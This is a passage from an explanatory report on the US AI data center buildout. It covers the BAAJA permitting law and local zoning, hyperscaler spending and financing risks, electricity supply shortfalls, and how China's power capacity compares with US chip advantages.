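BAAJA's changes to environmental review apply to all kinds of projects that need federal approval. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's likely effects before approving it. BAAJA exempts projects with only limited federal involvement and sets deadlines of one and two years for reviews, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). Opponents generally have 150 days to challenge an approval in court. The law also limits who can sue and makes it harder for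 judges to block construction, as the Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reported. It also makes it much harder for a new president to undo permits that a previous one lawfully granted.

None of this changes zoning, so a county can still refuse a data center, and a state or town can still pass a moratorium. If Meyer and Holzman are right about where projects get blocked, the permitting law Congress has spent years negotiating doesn't address the most important permit, which is local approval. Clements agreed that local governments keep their authority over the data center, but pointed out that a federal decision may now put a power line very close to a town that is still arguing about the data center it would serve.

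### Critics and defenders

Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned that BAAJA would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout". Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called the bill the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. Tribal nations feared that agencies wouldn't properly consult them. The NAACP opposed the bill, while the AFL-CIO and other unions supported it. Geman (2026) reported in *House sends sweeping energy permitting bill to Trump* that most Democrats voted no even though renewable energy groups backed the bill.

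The critics' best argument is that residents may have too little time to bring a challenge. Earthjustice's *How We Rallied a Big Coalition* objected to a 90-day limit in a different bill on the grounds that data center developers often use shell companies and non-disclosure agreements. Residents may not learn who is building what until much of the period has passed. The same objection applies to BAAJA's limit, though it is longer, at 150 days.

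Meyer and Holzman reply that data centers are mostly private projects on private land, where the local vote matters more than a federal lawsuit. They add that Earthjustice itself "strongly" supports the transmission section. They also cite a leaked transcript showing that opponents planned, within hours of the bill's release, to tie it to data centers in their messaging. The transcript explains why the argument was so widespread but doesn't show that it was wrong. Meyer and Holzman also reject some supporters' claim that the law wouldn't help data centers at all. The White House has undercut that claim by presenting the law as a way to build more of them. Kevin Chen, a lawyer who has studied the act, told Meyer and Holzman that it was "sort of a mixed bag" for the industry.

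After the signing, Heatmap News sided with the law more openly. In its commentary, it called BAAJA politically wise and the law's transmission changes historic. It also complained that many critics, who said they wanted to revisit the bill next year with Democrats in control of Congress, were "infuriatingly vague" about which changes to NEPA they would accept. This is a fair criticism of their negotiating tactics, but it doesn't address the concerns of residents who want more than 150 days.

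The critics' fears look most realistic on federal land, where the local vote may not count. The local government of Boulder City, Nevada, blocked a data center, but the federal Bureau of Land Management let the developer build on a federal parcel next to the town. Two environmental groups have appealed the approval of the 167-megawatt project, according to CleanTechnica's *Appeal Challenges Public Lands Data Center in Nevada* (2026). BAAJA makes such projects easier. They are still rare, with 17 applications on the bureau's land compared with more than 2,800 data centers in development nationwide. Many federal sites also lack power and construction infrastructure, which could cost as much as the data center itself, so building on federal land is a poor way around local refusals for now.

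A bigger uncertainty is whether developers will use the grid that the law is meant to build. Meyer and Holzman think BAAJA does more for power lines than for pipelines, but the law doesn't stop developers from building on-site gas plants. Portuondo (2026), in *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, expects a fight over where the new investment goes, since Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who helped write the law, wanted more renewable projects and Trump doesn't. Some activists had asked Congress to drop the transmission section because data centers use electricity. Meyer and Holzman thought this would backfire because the country would stay dependent on fossil fuels without new lines.

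## AI companies' spending plans and the race with China

The largest AI companies have not planned smaller data centers in response to the obstacles to building them. In February 2026, Meyer told Heatmap listeners to expect $600 billion to $700 billion of data center investment that year. By October, four hyperscalers alone planned up to $740 billion of capital spending, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026): about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Google's parent Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Capital spending also includes items such as Amazon's warehouses, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable.

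It's hard to see where all the data centers this money could buy would get their electricity. At Asterisk's estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, $740 billion would pay for about 25 gigawatts of data centers in one year. The IEA's projection for 2030 implies 43 gigawatts of continuous power, which might take 60 gigawatts of capacity because data centers don't always run at full power. Four companies spending at this pace would build that much in two and a half years. Some of the money surely goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and a gigawatt may cost more than $30 billion by now. But the delay may also explain some of the gap between the spending and the projection, with companies paying today for buildings and chips that will get their electricity later.

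### When something else runs out first

A data center needs power, chips, memory and money, and the scarcest of them limits how much computing gets built. Suppose that in some year the industry can get enough electricity for 20 gigawatts of new data centers, enough chips for 15 and enough money for 25. It will build 15, and another five gigawatts of power plants would not increase that. If lenders pull back until there is only enough money for 10, financing becomes the limit, and some of the chips and power go unused.

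The IEA outlook that Meyer cited in November 2026 lists several of these shortages. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), they include memory, chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), slow grid connections and scarce power equipment. The list doesn't show which shortage limits growth, and this probably differs between companies. One may have chips in storage but no grid connection, while another may have a powered building but be waiting for memory.

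Money differs from the other three limits because a company with enough of it can ease them, by paying for on-site gas power or outbidding rivals for chips. Tighter credit therefore wouldn't simply replace power as the limit, because a small developer that could no longer afford its own gas plant would have to wait for a grid connection again.

In late 2025, money was still easy to get. Fortune's *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (2025) counted at least $175 billion of US credit deals for data centers that year. Scott Wilcoxen, who runs digital infrastructure banking at JPMorgan, said the deals had outgrown the specialized debt markets bankers normally use. The investor Howard Marks complained that some of the hyperscalers' debt paid only about one percentage point more than US government bonds. He was warning about careless lenders, but such a small premium is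 also good evidence that a lack of finance wasn't holding back any large company.

That has become less certain. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reported in October that the boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than their businesses brought in. A company in that position must borrow or draw on its savings to keep building at the same pace.

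### Who loses if demand falls short

Meyer and Jenkins discussed this question on the November 19, 2025 episode of Shift Key. Their guest was Advait Arun, who studies infrastructure finance at the Center for Public Enterprise, a think tank, and had just published the paper *Bubble or Nothing*. The notes for Heatmap's *How Clean Energy Could Prepare for an AI Bubble* (2025) include the questions of what bets the AI companies are making, how likely they are to pay off, and "who stands to lose big" if they don't.

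Arun thinks the weakest companies are the ones that supply the hyperscalers, as he explained in PREA Quarterly's *Data center financing* (2026). A hyperscaler often rents its data center from a developer who borrowed to build it. It may also rent computing from a "neocloud", a company that owns AI chips and borrows against them. The leases run 10 to 15 years and the loans on the buildings 15 to 30, but the chips may need replacing after three to six. Borrowers therefore have to refinance along the way, and a frightened lender can refuse.

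CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, has raised more than $12 billion in loans, much of it at interest rates of 10% to 14%. Microsoft and Nvidia supply over 70% of its revenue, and it has committed to $56 billion of leases over about a decade. If Microsoft wanted less computing, CoreWeave would still owe the rent. Microsoft could use its own spare data centers for the cloud services it already sells at a profit.

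By the summer of 2026, Arun was less worried about a sudden collapse, because the hyperscalers had started taking on more of the risk. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl raised $27 billion through a bond for Meta's Hyperion data center in Louisiana. Meta promised to cover construction overruns and guaranteed part of the site's value. In at least one other deal, the hyperscaler has agreed to start paying its lease when construction ends, even if the power connection isn't ready.

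Only a very rich tenant can make that last promise, because it requires the tenant to pay for the grid's delays. Arun expects the energy shortage to leave the market to the hyperscalers "simply because no one else can play in it", and the sector to grow more slowly as a result. If he is right, a power shortage can shut out smaller companies even where the hyperscalers can afford to wait.

Power plants built for the boom could long outlast the chips they supply. If the demand disappeared, the loss would depend on who owned the plant and whether it had a grid connection. An off-grid plant like Amazon's GW Ranch couldn't sell its electricity to anyone else until it got a connection, so its owners and lenders would take the loss. A plant with a grid connection could keep selling power, probably at lower prices. That would be good for other customers, unless a regulated utility had built the plant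 and regulators let it recover the cost through everyone's bills. BAAJA's upfront charges cover grid upgrades but not the power plant.

Meyer asked about a bubble again in August 2026, in a Heatmap interview with Katie Rae, who runs the venture capital firm Engine Ventures. Rae expects some projects to crash and the industry to build too much of some things and too little of others. But she doesn't believe anybody will want less AI, and she sees other uses for the extra power, such as removing salt from seawater. She has a financial stake in this forecast, because her firm invests in fusion and battery companies that would do well if she is right.

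### Meyer's 2025 warning about supply

Meyer had described his own version of the bust in a 2025 article, *The Electricity Affordability Crisis Is Coming*. In that scenario, speculative developers apply to several utilities for the same data center, and each utility adds it to its forecast. In some places, the queue to connect is little more than an Excel file whose order shifts with local politics. When the speculators give up and the AI boom slows somewhat, part of the forecast demand disappears.

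But he didn't think this would be enough to end the growth in electricity demand, because data centers accounted for less than half of it. Electric car sales would also have to disappoint, planned factories would have to go unbuilt, and the country would have to enter a mild recession. In most other scenarios, he wrote, "it's time to hold on".

Meyer's main worry was that the supply of electricity wouldn't keep up. Official projections showed US electricity use growing 1.7% in the next few years, after 0.1% a year from 2005 to 2020. Manufacturers had already sold nearly all the large gas turbines they would make until the end of the decade. North America's capacity to export liquefied gas was on course to double between 2024 and 2028, which would leave power plants competing with foreign buyers for fuel. Tariffs had pushed up the cost of copper and steel. And the One Big Beautiful Bill Act,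 which became law on July 4, 2025, had just repealed many of the tax credits for wind and solar power.

Energy Innovation's *Updated Economic Impacts of U.S. Senate Passed One Big Beautiful Bill Act* projects that the law will leave the country with 340 gigawatts less generating capacity by 2035. If all of that were wind and solar running at 30% of capacity on average, the loss would equal about 100 gigawatts of continuous power. That's more than twice what the IEA expects AI to add to electricity demand worldwide by 2030, although most of the lost power would presumably have gone to other customers.

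The article is about household bills, and Meyer didn't present the repeal as a limit on AI. He cited a projection by Princeton's REPEAT Project, which Jenkins leads, that the law would add $165 a year to Americans' electricity bills by the end of the decade. Energy Innovation expects household energy costs to rise by $170 a year, but not until 2035. Increases of this size would matter little to a developer with $20 billion of chips to power.

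The missing plants could still delay that developer. The energy investor John Arnold told Meyer in a Heatmap interview that solar and batteries made up the vast majority of the generation added in the United States in 2025, so the repeal hits the sources the country had been building most. The turbine shortage, by contrast, has turned out to be less of a limit than Meyer's article implied.

### China's electricity and America's chips

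According to Caithness Business' *What China Understands About AI and Energy That the US Doesn’t* (2026), former US Treasury secretary Hank Paulson argues that the United States still leads in AI technology but that electricity shortages could become a major constraint. China adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States, so on this view it will be able to power AI more easily.

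How much power a country can supply to data centers also depends on the rest of its growing electricity demand, which China now meets with capacity to spare. Noema's *Green Giant* quotes figures from the energy think tank Ember showing that growth in clean generation covered 84% of the growth in China's electricity demand in 2024 and more than all of it in 2025, when fossil fuel use fell by 2%. If China's coal plants are running less, it can supply new data centers by running those plants more, without waiting for new plants.

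Cheap power can also make up for worse chips, because a data center can do the same work with more of them and more electricity. If electricity is as small a part of the total cost as it is in American data centers, even doubling the amount used for each task wouldn't be ruinous. This is the best version of the argument because it accounts for China's weakness in chips.

It can do so only if China has enough chips of some kind. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the usual reply to Paulson's argument is that Chinese companies can't get enough good ones. If China has electricity for 25 gigawatts of AI computing but chips for only five, more power plants won't help it. The United States would have the chips but lack the electricity, so neither country can judge its position by counting power plants alone.

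The American power shortage looks easier to fix with money than China's chip shortage, at least for now. US companies can pay extra for on-site gas, and Arnold told Heatmap that developers in Texas can add new demand and the generation to serve it relatively easily. China can't simply buy the chips that export restrictions block. That may change over ten years, since Chinese chipmakers could catch up in the time it takes the United States to finish a single interstate power line.

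The two countries' shortages are also more connected than the word "race" suggests. Brookings' *Interwoven frontiers* describes an "under-appreciated technical overlap" between them, and power equipment is an example. On a recent visit to China, Arnold found spare capacity to make transformers and switchgear, the equipment that controls and protects electrical circuits. American developers are short of both. He asked whether the United States should use that capacity "to try to beat them on the AI side".

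### What Meyer has said about China

Meyer doesn't appear to have published a full argument about the AI race with China. When Arnold raised the idea of using Chinese equipment, Meyer didn't say whether he supported it, but he said he had heard that, as data centers expand, the government and companies are letting Chinese technology come "closer and closer to the chips themselves". Arnold had the impression that American policymakers would accept Chinese equipment at the edge of the grid but not in its backbone, where a shutdown would do more damage. Equipment on a campus that runs on its own gas plant would seem to be about as far from the backbone as possible, though neither of them made that point.

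Most of Meyer's questions to Arnold were about manufacturing. He asked what had surprised Arnold in the factories and whether China's huge number of consumers helped its companies learn faster. Meyer, who said he had never been to China, was more willing to give an opinion on industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries. He said "what's new is that it works", and that economists could easily dismiss it while it seemed to fail.

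Meyer returned to the subject in August, telling Rae that China's system involves a lot of corruption and picking of winners, but that it can bring slow-developing technology to market in a way the American system "maybe struggles to do". Rae answered that China has the advantage in making familiar products, such as solar panels, more cheaply, but that the same rules don't apply to real breakthroughs. Even if Rae is right, China keeps its advantage in transformers and switchgear, which are familiar products that American data centers are waiting for.

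### Building abroad

In his November 2026 conversation with Clements for Heatmap News, Meyer said that if Americans keep refusing data centers, public unease about AI would eventually lead companies to build them outside the United States. He named no countries and gave no numbers, and he added, "I don't have a good answer here."

Moving a data center project abroad, like moving it to the next county, would mostly delay a company, since its engineers can use the computing from home. But the company would depend on a foreign government for electricity and permits. That matters a good deal to people who see AI as a contest between nations, and much less to customers who just want the service. A foreign site can offer a faster grid connection or more willing neighbors, but a developer that is short of chips or credit will have the same problem there.
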